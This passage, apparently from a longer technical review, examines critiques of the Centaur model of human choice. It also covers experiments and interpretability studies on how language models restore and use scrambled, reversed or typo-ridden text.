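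In 159 of the 160 experiments, Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists build for particular kinds of task. This figure comes from *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique that values the data but questions what the model contributes to theory. Centaur's developers trained it on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Centaur also made successful predictions in situations that were not in its training data.

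In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argued that much of this success came from patterns in the order of people's choices. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may be likely to press it again, whatever the experiment is about. They found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even when its input described no psychological task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

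Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further by altering Centaur's usual input, which consists of instructions and a transcript. In one experiment, the instructions explain that the participant will plant trees in two gardens and must learn which type grows best in each, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. The transcript then describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed. Liu and Ding tested three alterations on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best.

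| Version | What Centaur received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | The transcript only | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks |
| Misleading instructions | The transcript, after an order to answer J every time | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks |
| No context | Only the sequence of keys pressed | Significantly better than the cognitive models on two of the four tasks |

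They scored each version by the negative logarithm of the probability that Centaur gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower scores are better. A probability of 80% gives a score of 0.22, and a probability of 50%, the same as guessing between two options, gives 0.69. Centaur also beat the original Llama model on two tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The three versions support this to different degrees. Removing the instructions still leaves details in the transcript such as how many points the participant would have earned by planting the tree. A human reader could work out the task from those details, so Centaur's success without the instructions is weak evidence that it relies on such cues.

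The misleading version was meant to deal with this problem, but Centaur was trained to predict what people do, not to follow instructions. The participants never saw the instruction to answer J, and the transcript shows them pressing other keys. A reader who understood everything would soon conclude that the participants were ignoring the instruction, and would predict their choices from the rest of the transcript.

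A fairer test would use contradictory instructions that change what people do. Researchers could tell new participants to earn as few points as possible, record their choices, and check whether Centaur's predictions shifted with the instructions from the first few trials, before the participants' earlier choices revealed the new goal.

The result without context is the most damaging to Centaur. Given only a sequence of keys, with no mention of gardens or points, it still beat models built by specialists on two tasks. But that result only compares Centaur with other theories, and doesn't show that it fails to use the context when it has it. In all four tasks, Centaur predicted choices significantly better from the original input than from any altered version.

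Centaur's success with new participants shows that it had not merely memorised individuals, but not that it used the meaning of the text, because a habit such as repeating the last choice would carry over from one group of people to another. Nai Ding compared this to a student who learns tricks for guessing exam answers, which go undetected as long as the real exam allows the same tricks. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme, but that the critics had "done enough to shift the burden of proof". The Centaur team had not responded to Live Science's questions by the time the article was published.

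*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026) makes the disagreement more precise by dividing Centaur's input into the instructions, the things shown to the participant, the feedback and the earlier choices. One hypothesis is that Centaur uses only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding's results count against this for their four tasks, because Centaur did worse when given only those choices.

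A second hypothesis is that Centaur uses the layout of the transcript but not the meaning of its sentences. Neither earlier critique could test this, because deleting the sentences removes both. An experiment could separate the two by keeping every sentence about trees and points in place but filling in random values. If Centaur's predictions stayed just as accurate, it would have been using the layout and not the meaning.

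## When completion and restoration come apart

When Yu and colleagues spelled the words of mathematics problems backwards, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 68.1% at restoring the text but solved only 5.8% of the problems. The gap suggests that restoring a text and working from it are separate abilities. Psychologists test such claims by looking for dissociations, in which one ability changes while another stays the same or changes in the opposite direction.

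### What a dissociation can show

In a single dissociation, a change lowers the score on one test but not on another. Suppose a model restores 97% of words whether the swapped letters are at the beginning or the end, but solves fewer problems when they are at the beginning. Swaps at the beginning might interfere with its reasoning but not its reading, or the restoration test might be too easy to show a difference in reading. GPT-4o scored between 97% and 98% at restoring text with three of Yu and colleagues' milder kinds of damage, which left little room for a difference to appear.

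In a double dissociation, one change lowers only the score on test A and another lowers only the score on test B, so the explanation can't be that one test is harder. The best-known examples come from brain injuries. Some patients understand speech fairly well but struggle to produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little.

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering functionally independent mental processes* that even a double dissociation can come from a single ability. The invented scores below show how.

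| Damage to the text | Level of the ability | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 90% | 90% |
| Mild | Medium | 90% | 50% |
| Severe | Low | 50% | 50% |

Mild damage lowers only the score on test B, and increasing the damage from mild to severe lowers only the score on test A. Both scores still depend on the same ability, but test B needs a high level of it and test A needs only a medium level.

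The crossover argument assumes that having more of an ability never lowers a model's score on either test. Suppose both scores depend only on the level of one ability, *x*. If the model restores text better in one condition than in another, *x* must be higher in that condition, so its completion score should be at least as high there too. If the completion score is lower, the two scores can't both depend on *x* alone.

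Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test because having more of an ability can sometimes lower a score. For example, a fluent reader might be better at restoring jumbled words but worse at noticing them. They looked for a reversed association, in which two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. A single ability can't produce this pattern, even if it raises one score and lowers the other.

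A crossover shows that at least two things affect the scores, but the second need not be an ability and can even be the scoring formula. When Cao and colleagues increased the share of scrambled words from 20% to 100%, GPT-4's recovery rate rose from 93.8% to 95.9%, while its accuracy on questions about scrambled passages fell from 97.4% to 93.4%. The recovery rate rose only because there was more damage to repair. GPT-4 left more errors in each sentence, so when restoration is measured by remaining errors, it got worse along with accuracy.

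### Why a shared ranking is weak evidence

Yu and colleagues concluded that their completion and perception tests agree, because the types of damage ranked similarly on both tests for seven of the eight models. The rankings should be similar if both tests depend on a single ability, but they could also be similar if the tests depend on different abilities.

As fog thickens, for example, a driver gets worse at reading road signs and at judging the distance to the car ahead. Ranking light, moderate and dense fog by difficulty would give the same order for both tasks, even if the driver used entirely different abilities for each. The types of damage Yu and colleagues used also range from mild to severe. Swapping the last two letters of a word leaves most of it intact, unlike shuffling all the letters, so shuffled words would be harder on almost any test that requires reading them.

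Comparing conditions of similar severity, or different problems with the same kind of damage, is more informative. Yu and colleagues' results include a useful pair, full shuffling and reversal. Of their two strongest models, the one that scores higher on full shuffling scores lower on reversal.

| Model | Damage | Restoration score | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All letters shuffled | 68.3% | 45.0% |
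| GPT-4o-mini | Words reversed | 80.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | All letters shuffled | 93.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | Words reversed | 95.3% | 68.3% |

Both models were better at restoring reversed text than shuffled text, but solved fewer of the reversed problems. GPT-4o's restoration score was only 1.5 points higher for reversed text, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini's restoration score was more than 12 points higher and its completion score more than 19 points lower, and differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

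GPT-4o-mini's results also appear to meet Dunn and Kirsner's stricter standard. It solves far more than 45% of intact GSM8K problems, and restoring an intact text only requires copying it. Both scores therefore drop from intact to shuffled text, then move in opposite directions from shuffled to reversed text.

### How small errors add up

The meaning of the restoration scores depends on whether Yu and colleagues scored whole problems or single words. They did not specify this, but they probably scored single words. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 72.8% on fully shuffled text. If this was the share of problems it restored perfectly, and each problem had 20 damaged words, it would have restored about 98% of those words. Yet in Cao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo removed only 78% of the damage from fully shuffled news sentences. Those sentences were less familiar and their short words were scrambled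 too, but this probably doesn't account for the whole difference. It is also hard to believe that Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, restored 91% of the shuffled words, as its score of 16.6% would imply. Yu and colleagues probably scored only the damaged words, since Gemma-2-2B could have got more than 16.6% by copying the short words that the shuffling left intact.

If the scores are for single words, a large gap between restoration and completion is to be expected. Suppose a problem depends on six damaged words, and a model recovers each one independently. The chance that it recovers all six is:

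share of problems with all six words = (restoration score)⁶

For GPT-3.5-turbo on reversed text, this is 0.681⁶, or about 10%. The model also gets some intact problems wrong, so the 5.8% it actually solved is close to the expected rate. The gap between 68.1% and 5.8% is therefore not good evidence of two abilities.

This explanation doesn't work for the crossovers, because the formula always predicts more solved problems when the restoration score is higher.

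| Model | Damage | Predicted share with all six words | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All letters shuffled | 10% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Words reversed | 28% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | All letters shuffled | 68% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | Words reversed | 75% | 68.3% |

No single number of essential words fits both of GPT-4o-mini's results. The same problems would need about two essential words to fit its result on shuffled text and about six to fit its result on reversed text.

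### Other explanations for the crossovers

The two scores may depend on different words. GSM8K problems contain many people's names, and an unusual name can be impossible to restore once its letters are shuffled, whereas a model that has found the pattern can easily restore a reversed one. Getting a name wrong lowers the restoration score but rarely changes the answer to the problem. Names could therefore explain part of the improvement in restoration, though not why the models solved fewer problems.

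Damaged numbers could explain that. In Yu and colleagues' examples of shuffled text, words of up to three letters stay intact, which would include "two", "six" and "ten". If their reversal program did not make the same exception, it turned "ten" into "net". It may also have reversed digits, turning 12 into 21. A few changes like these would barely affect a restoration score based on all the damaged words, but would make many calculations wrong.

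The restoration prompt also mentioned the damage, while the completion prompt did not, so the models might find the reversal pattern only when told the text is damaged. However, the summary prompts didn't mention the damage either, and both models' summaries were closer to their summaries of intact text when the words were reversed than when they were shuffled.

The summaries therefore show the same pattern as restoration, and only the mathematics scores go the other way. This makes damaged numbers a more likely explanation than unnoticed reversal, because a summary can get a number wrong and still closely resemble the original. Researchers could check by repeating the comparison with all digits and number words left intact. If the crossover disappeared, it would have come from how the researchers damaged the text and would not be evidence of a difference between restoring text and using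 it.

### Task demands

Passing a test requires abilities besides the one it is meant to measure. These additional requirements are called task demands. A child who understands a story may fail a test on it because the question is confusing or because answering requires holding too much in memory.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should apply this distinction to machines too. For example, image-recognition programs confidently label some pictures that look like static to people. This difference may come at least partly from the task rather than from how people and machines see, because the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels and the people did not.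 When Firestone and a colleague gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess the machine's answer, the people were often right.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) measured how task demands affect language models' performance. To test grammar, they either asked a model which of two sentences was grammatical or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities is less demanding because the model doesn't have to understand a question about grammar. Across four kinds of task, models did worse with the more demanding method, and the difference was largest for models that were smaller or had less training. A difficult format can therefore make a small model look further behind a large one than it is.

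Restoration is a demanding format in this sense, and some of Cao and colleagues' results show what can happen when a model hasn't learned how to restore text. The figures below are for text in which the first and last letters of each word stayed in place. The last column corrects for the questions each model could answer when random letters replaced the passage.

| Model | Recovery rate | Questions answered correctly | Corrected retention |
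|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180b | 83% | 74.3% | 62% |
| Llama-2-70b | 71% | 80.6% | 75% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | Below 0 | 82.7% | 74% |

Flan-T5-xxl, a Google model trained to follow instructions, restored nothing but was better than Falcon-180b at answering questions about scrambled text. It seems to have mostly copied the scrambled sentences. When 20% of the words were scrambled, its versions averaged 27.1 changes from the originals, exactly as many as the scrambled sentences. When it was shown three worked examples, it removed 39% of this damage, so it must have failed partly because of how the researchers asked. But the examples hardly helped when every longer word was scrambled, and the model may have been unable to restore those sentences with any prompt.

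The question-answering test was also easier because the answer choices were intact, so recognising one phrase in the passage could be enough to answer correctly. Flan-T5-xxl's result shows that the model could use some of the scrambled text, but not that it had recovered all of it and just couldn't write it out.

Cao and colleagues' training experiment also showed a gap between restoring words and answering questions within one model. The copy of Llama-2-13b that they trained on typos became much better at restoring scrambled words whose first letters stayed in place, but only slightly better, if at all, at answering questions about text containing them. The copy trained on fully shuffled words improved at both. Training on typos may have taught the first copy the restoration task more than it improved its reading.

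Researchers could use task demands to excuse every failure. The explanation is useful only if they name a particular demand, so that someone can remove it and see whether the score improves.

### Sorting answers by whether the model rewrote the problem

In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues compared restoration and completion problem by problem. Averages can't show whether the problems a model restores are the ones it solves. Their main experiment put an invisible character after every character in GSM8K problems, including spaces. People see no difference, but the model receives each word as single letters separated by meaningless characters.

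Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 94.1% of the intact problems and 43.4% of the damaged ones. It ran in non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning it can do before answering. Zhuo and colleagues sorted its replies by whether they included a clean version of the problem.

| Clean version in the reply | Share of replies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22.4% | 93% |
| Faulty | 44.9% | 28% |
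| None | 32.7% | 33% |

The model did almost as well after a correct rewriting as it did on intact problems, but after a faulty one it did slightly worse than with no rewriting. Zhuo and colleagues combined the first two rows, which gives 49.6% correct, and concluded that rewriting is associated with success. In the separate figures, this holds only when the rewriting is correct.

These percentages are not causal evidence, because the model determined which problems it rewrote. Short, simple problems are probably easier both to restore and to solve. When the researchers asked for a rewrite, the share of replies with a correct clean version rose to 82.2%, but the model solved only 76% of those problems, down from 93%. The extra problems it restored were probably harder on average, which fits this explanation.

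The researchers chose the prompt and used the same problems each time, so the results are causal evidence of the prompt's effect. They also tested Llama-3.1-70B, a larger Meta model.

| Prompt | Qwen3-30B, correct answers | Qwen3-30B, no clean version | Llama-3.1-70B, correct answers | Llama-3.1-70B, no clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 43.4% | 32.7% | 10.0% | 95.1% |
| Instruction to remove the invisible characters | 66.0% | 0.5% | 16.2% | 73.3% |
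| One worked example | 78.8% | 0.1% | 50.8% | 0% |

A single example raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 10.0% to 50.8%, so its low score in the first row largely reflected performance rather than competence at reading this kind of text. The instruction helped much less, apparently because the model usually didn't follow it.

The instruction to rewrite the problem also told the models that the text contained many invisible, meaningless characters. Knowing this might have helped them even without a rewrite. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another prompt that mentions the characters but doesn't ask for a clean version.

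### Requiring and forbidding a rewriting

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of rewriting. Zhuo and colleagues damaged between 30% and 100% of the words longer than two letters and left digits unchanged. They either shuffled the letters in each damaged word or made four typing errors in it (one deletion, one substitution, one swap and one insertion). They then told Qwen3-30B either to rewrite the problem or not to.

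| Damage | Words damaged | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled letters | 30% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| Shuffled letters | 50% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Shuffled letters | 70% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled letters | 100% | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Typing errors | 30% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| Typing errors | 50% | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
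| Typing errors | 70% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Typing errors | 100% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

With up to 70% of the words shuffled, the model's solve rate was seven to nine percentage points higher when it had to rewrite the problems than when it was not allowed to. This is good evidence that writing out the text helps. When every word was shuffled, rewriting made no difference.

The 1.1-point difference for the lightest typing errors is too small to show that rewriting helped, though Zhuo and colleagues also count this as a case where it did. When 70% of the words had typing errors, requiring a rewrite seems to have hurt performance. Typing errors remove letters as well as moving them, so the model often can't identify the original word, and writing down a guess may commit it to a wrong version of the problem.

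The model kept most of its accuracy even when Zhuo and colleagues told it not to rewrite the problems. If it obeyed, it usually didn't need to write out a restored version to solve a problem. But the researchers don't report how often it obeyed, and without the instruction it had rewritten almost every problem with shuffled letters.

Zhuo and colleagues provide a clearer example of completion without restoration. They left the spelling intact but made the tokenizer split every word into single letters. Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4% of the problems, and they saw no attempt in the models' replies to put the words back together. The split words therefore account for only a small part of the damage that invisible characters did, and most of it must have come from the meaningless characters between the letters.

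When the model did write a clean version, it produced whole words or large pieces of them, even after an example that spelled out the text letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues infer that the model had already recovered each word internally, and that writing out the problem helped it understand the problem as a whole. This would explain why rewriting helps but is often unnecessary.

The sorting of replies has weaknesses. Qwen3-30B did both the mathematics and the sorting. The researchers prompted it in Chinese and told it to count a direct translation as "no clean version", so some replies in that group may have restored the problem in Chinese. It may also have accepted too many rewritings as correct. When every eligible word had typing errors, it classed 16.2% of all replies as containing a correct rewriting, but only 3.3% of those reached the right answer. Many of these rewritings must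 have contained mistakes, because a correct one should be about as easy to solve as the original. The scores in the table above don't depend on the sorting, which is another reason to trust them more.

### Different kinds of damage

In Zhuo and colleagues' results, which model did better also depended on the type of damage. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B did almost equally well on intact problems. Llama-3.1-70B solved more problems at every level of typing errors, including 62.5% to 48.2% at the lowest level. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% and Llama-3.1-70B solved 10.0%.

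A single ability to handle damaged text can't explain both rankings of the two models. Task demands explain part of the difference, because one worked example reduced Qwen3-30B's lead on invisible characters from 33 points to 28. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers prompted Llama in English. Still, it suggests that results can differ as much between completion tests as between completion and restoration tests, and that a model's result with one kind of damage poorly predicts its result with another.

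DeepSeek-Reasoner from 2025, the strongest model in the study, solved 94.4% of the intact school mathematics problems and 90.4% when the letters of every eligible word were shuffled. This test is therefore too easy to reveal much about the best current models. Researchers would need to damage the text more severely to find out whether completion and restoration still diverge.

### Using the same problems for both tests

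Yu and colleagues tested both restoration and completion on GSM8K text, but compared only the averages. If a model restores 70 problems out of 100 and solves 60, it may have restored all 60 of the problems it solved, or as few as 30 of them.

A better experiment would test both restoration and completion with two kinds of damage, shuffling and reversal. The researcher would write new problems, keep those that the model reliably solves when they are intact, and present each one in four separate conversations, one for each combination of damage and test. Both kinds of damage would affect the same words and leave numbers unchanged. The researcher would tell the model every time that some words are damaged, and the prompts for the two tests would differ only in the task.

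The problems should need little reasoning, so that a wrong answer is more likely to come from misreading. *SubTokenTest* (2026) does this with practical tasks that require attention to the characters within tokens, to separate failures caused by tokenization from failures of complex reasoning. A restoration should count as correct if it preserves everything needed for the answer, even if a name is wrong. For each kind of damage, every problem then falls into one of four groups.

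| | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Restored** | The model could recover the text and use it | The model could recover the text but did not use it successfully |
| **Not restored** | The model used enough of the text without being able to write it out | There is no sign that the model recovered enough of the text |

If GPT-4o-mini's crossover comes from a difference between restoring text and using it, reversal should put more problems in the top-right group than shuffling does. The researcher could then give the model its own restored version of each of those problems as a new question. If the model now answers correctly, its restoration was good enough, and it failed earlier because it did not use what it could recover.

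Some problems will land in the top-right or bottom-left group by chance, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The researcher should therefore run each test several times and check how often repeated runs give different results for the same problem. Disagreement between the two tests is evidence that they measure different things only if it is more frequent than this.

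## What happens inside a model when words are damaged

Qwen3-30B solved most of Zhuo and colleagues' mathematics problems even when it received every word as single letters. The researchers inferred from its replies that it had rebuilt the words internally. Others have looked for rebuilt words directly in models' computations.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, has 32. Each token starts as a row of values, and every layer changes that row in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then the feed-forward step transforms each row separately. Researchers call the row at each layer the token's hidden state. In models like Llama, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so when a word is split into several tokens, the last one is the first place where the model can combine them all.

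### How fragments become a word

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) split words that are normally single tokens into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, the researchers compared the hidden state of the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They counted the word as retrieved if the closest embedding was the original word's. In Llama 2-7B, the retrieval rate peaked at over 80% around layer 15, and 93% of the words were retrieved at some layer. When the researchers added a typo instead (a swapped, missing or extra letter), the rate peaked at about 40%, and 66% of the words were retrieved at some layer.

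Longer or rarer words have no single row to compare with, because the tokenizer always splits them. For these words, the researchers copied the last fragment's hidden state into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. Llama 2-7B wrote out the whole word 64% of the time with states from the best layers, although it had never received such a state as input. It failed on about 23% of the words whichever layer the state came from. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words it can recognise from their fragments. This lexicon is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but does not cover every word.

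The researchers found two stages in the rebuilding. In the first two or three layers, the last fragment draws heavily on the earlier fragments through attention. After that, it largely ignores them. A few layers later, the feed-forward steps add values that resemble the row for the whole word. To test whether these additions matter, the researchers split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the additions that matched the whole word. Such matches occurred in about 5% of layers. Retrieval fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number at random had little effect.

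Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the start of this process more precisely by copying parts of the computation from one word to another. Llama 2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". The last fragment is the same, so any difference must come from the first. They copied the output of a single attention step in the model's second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and did the same for thousands of similar pairs. On average, this moved the final result 53% of the way towards the word in the first run.

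They then used pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output from the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward step combines that information with the last fragment. Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested, although in some the process took up to ten layers.

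How a word is split can determine whether the process succeeds. When Llama 2-7B received "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did for the intact word. When it received "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it had treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward stage as retrieving a word from memory, while Busigin and Pinter argue that the model composes the word at this stage. Their evidence is that the rebuilt word improved smoothly as they increased the strength of the feed-forward output from zero to its normal level. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because gradually adding a stored word to the hidden state could also produce a smooth improvement. Varying the input to the feed-forward stage would be a better test. The disagreement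 is also smaller than it sounds, since Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and say that it combines several stored patterns instead of looking up one entry.

### Decoding words from single letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme case, in which every letter is a separate token (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*). The spelling stays correct, but the model receives none of the usual tokens. It rebuilds them in its hidden states, a process the researchers call word recovery.

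To measure it, they compared the hidden state at each letter with the starting rows of all the tokens in the vocabulary and recorded the five closest matches. They pooled these guesses across the whole text and calculated a score for each layer:

recovery score = distinct original tokens found among the guesses ÷ distinct original tokens

For example, "the cat chased the dog" normally has five tokens, four of them distinct. Its 18 letters produce up to 90 guesses at each layer. If the guesses include "the", "cat" and "dog" but not "chased", the score is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

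The score is generous, because wrong guesses do not lower it and a token counts even if the match occurs at a letter in a different word. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis and accepted a token only when the match occurred at one of its own letters. The scores were slightly lower, but the patterns across layers and models were the same. In the main analysis, the highest score at any layer ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the model and question set.

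### Removing words and blocking attention

Decoding shows that a hidden state contains information about a word, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether a model depends on the recovered words, researchers have to interfere with that information and see whether the model's answers change.

Yang and colleagues did this by treating each word as a direction in the space of hidden states. They removed the part of the hidden state that pointed in that direction:

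new state = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*

Here *h* is the hidden state and *w* is the word's direction. Only the part of the state along *w* changes. If states had only two values and *w* were (1, 0), a state of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

Researchers removed the model's internal representation of each word at the positions of the word's own letters, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal began in the early layers, where words first become readable, but barely changed when it began late, probably because the model had already used the words by then.

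This is better evidence than decoding, but it has two weaknesses. Early layers may be sensitive to any disturbance, so the experiment needs a comparison that removes an unrelated word, which Yang and colleagues don't report. An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows why such a comparison matters. They asked Llama 2-7B for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It got 88% right with nothing deleted, 74% after random deletions from the feed-forward steps, and 41% after deletions that targeted the country's name. Without the random deletions for comparison, the whole 47-point drop would have seemed to come from losing the name.

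The other weakness is that Yang and colleagues searched for words using the rows that represent tokens on input, but removed the words' directions using the rows that the model uses to choose its output. These rows differ in Qwen2.5-7B, one of their three main models, so the experiment may not have removed exactly what the decoding found.

Their second experiment interfered with the recovery process instead of its result, by preventing letters in the same original token from exchanging information through attention. Letters in different tokens still could. Blocking this exchange from the early layers onwards greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking it only from later layers reduced accuracy much less. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores for every model and question set.

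One example suggests that the block can be quite specific. Given "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter, a model put the probability of "Paris" at 99.98%. When the researchers blocked attention only among the letters of "France", this fell to 18%, with Rome at 17%, Berlin at 12% and Madrid at 7%. The model still mostly predicted cities, so it had kept the gist of the question but lost track of the country. (Some of the other candidates, including Toronto and Frankfurt, aren't national capitals.)

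### Why recovery does not predict robustness

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, models that recover more words don't tend to lose less accuracy, though they might be expected to if models depend on recovered words. The corrected retention below uses a chance floor of 25% because most of the questions have four answer choices.

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Points lost with single letters | Corrected retention | Highest recovery score |
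|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 | 95% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 2.3 | 97% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 35.8 | 44% | 69.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest recovery score but lost the least accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more of the words but lost over half of its advantage over guessing.

Timing explains part of this, because Llama-3.2-3B recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Removing the tokens recovered early greatly reduced its accuracy, but removing words after the later stage had little effect. Its score of 69.9% therefore includes many words it recovered too late to use.

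But timing alone doesn't explain the differences between model families. Yang and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B, whose recovery across the layers was broadly similar to Qwen2.5-7B's. Mistral-7B's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell 58.4 points to 25.1%, about the same as random guessing.

Within a family, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points respectively, while Gemma-2-2B lost 33.7 points and Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5. However, these models were also larger, and larger models may be better at using whatever they recover. Two or three models per family are too few to separate these explanations.

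The score may also miss words that a model has recovered in a different form. Qwen2.5-7B scored 86% on two-letter tokens but only 39% on tokens of five or more letters. It still answered 93% of the questions correctly, which seems hard to do if it had lost most of the longer words. Perhaps it represents them in a way that doesn't resemble their starting rows, or needs only some of them to answer. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence that the information is missing than a high score is that it is there.

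### Word form and context

Most of these experiments kept the letters in the right order. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scrambled them to test whether models rely more on a word's remaining form or on the surrounding words. It used three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training).

The researchers chose words of at least ten letters that are normally single tokens and shuffled anywhere from none to all of the inner letters. For example, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". Separately, they replaced anywhere from none to all of the other words in the passage with underscores. They then measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the scrambled word's last fragment and that of the intact word.

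Scrambling made a large difference. With a quarter of the inner letters shuffled, the similarity was close to 1 by the final layer, but with all of them shuffled it reached only about 0.5. In the largest model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers. Removing context made almost no difference, apart from a slight drop when every other word was removed. Wei and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on word form and, unlike people, don't turn to context when the form gets worse.

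Context had little chance to help in this experiment. Words this long usually have only one solution when their first and last letters stay in place, so a model doesn't need the rest of the sentence. The measurement was also taken at the word's last fragment, which can't receive information from later text, so it would miss cases where a model might identify the word only after reading the rest of the sentence. In Cao and colleagues' study, GPT-4 correctly chose "recall" over "caller" and "cellar", which suggests that context matters when the letters allow several answers.

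Wei and colleagues also found that the last fragment of a word directs more attention to the word's other fragments as scrambling increases. A few of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) account for much of this. The researchers didn't switch these heads off, so it isn't clear whether the models need them to recover the words.

### Components that respond to typing errors

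In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) switched off model components. They gave ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They then inserted random letters or digits into important words, as in "a youneg s5wan".

A component that becomes more active might be responding to the extra tokens that a typo creates. To control for this, the researchers made a third version with correct spelling but as many tokens as the version with typos. They looked for neurons, the individual units in a feed-forward step, that were more active on the version with typos than on either of the other two, and called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

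If these neurons specialise in typos, switching them off should lower accuracy more on text with typos than on clean text. The table shows accuracy for one model from each family, with one typo in each damaged definition. The researchers used only definitions that the model answered correctly when clean, so the clean scores start at 100%.

| Model | Text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | "Typo neurons" off |
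|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | With typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With typo | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | With typo | 96% | 96% | 85% |

The neurons clearly matter, because switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons did little harm. But in six of the ten models, accuracy fell by more points on clean text than on text with typos. Only three models, all from the Qwen family, showed the opposite. Tsuji and colleagues therefore suggest that the neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure.

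The results for attention heads are less convincing. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off the "typo heads", and in most of the Llama models switching off either set reduced accuracy to below 20%. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish components that repair typos from those that typos disrupt. One of the "typo heads" in Gemma 2 9B normally responds to sentence boundaries, and they think typos merely interfere with it.

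They give context a larger role than Wei and colleagues do. All ten models had many "typo neurons" in their middle layers, which earlier research associates with combining information from across a text. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't test whether the neurons still worked without the context. A better test would scramble words whose letters can form more than one word, vary the context before and after them, and measure which word the model has settled on by the end of the sentence.

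### Does each model have its own "cognitive pattern"?

Yu and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for each text and calculated the cosine similarity between the intact and damaged versions at every layer. They mapped the results for each model and question set, with one row for each type of damage and one column for each layer.

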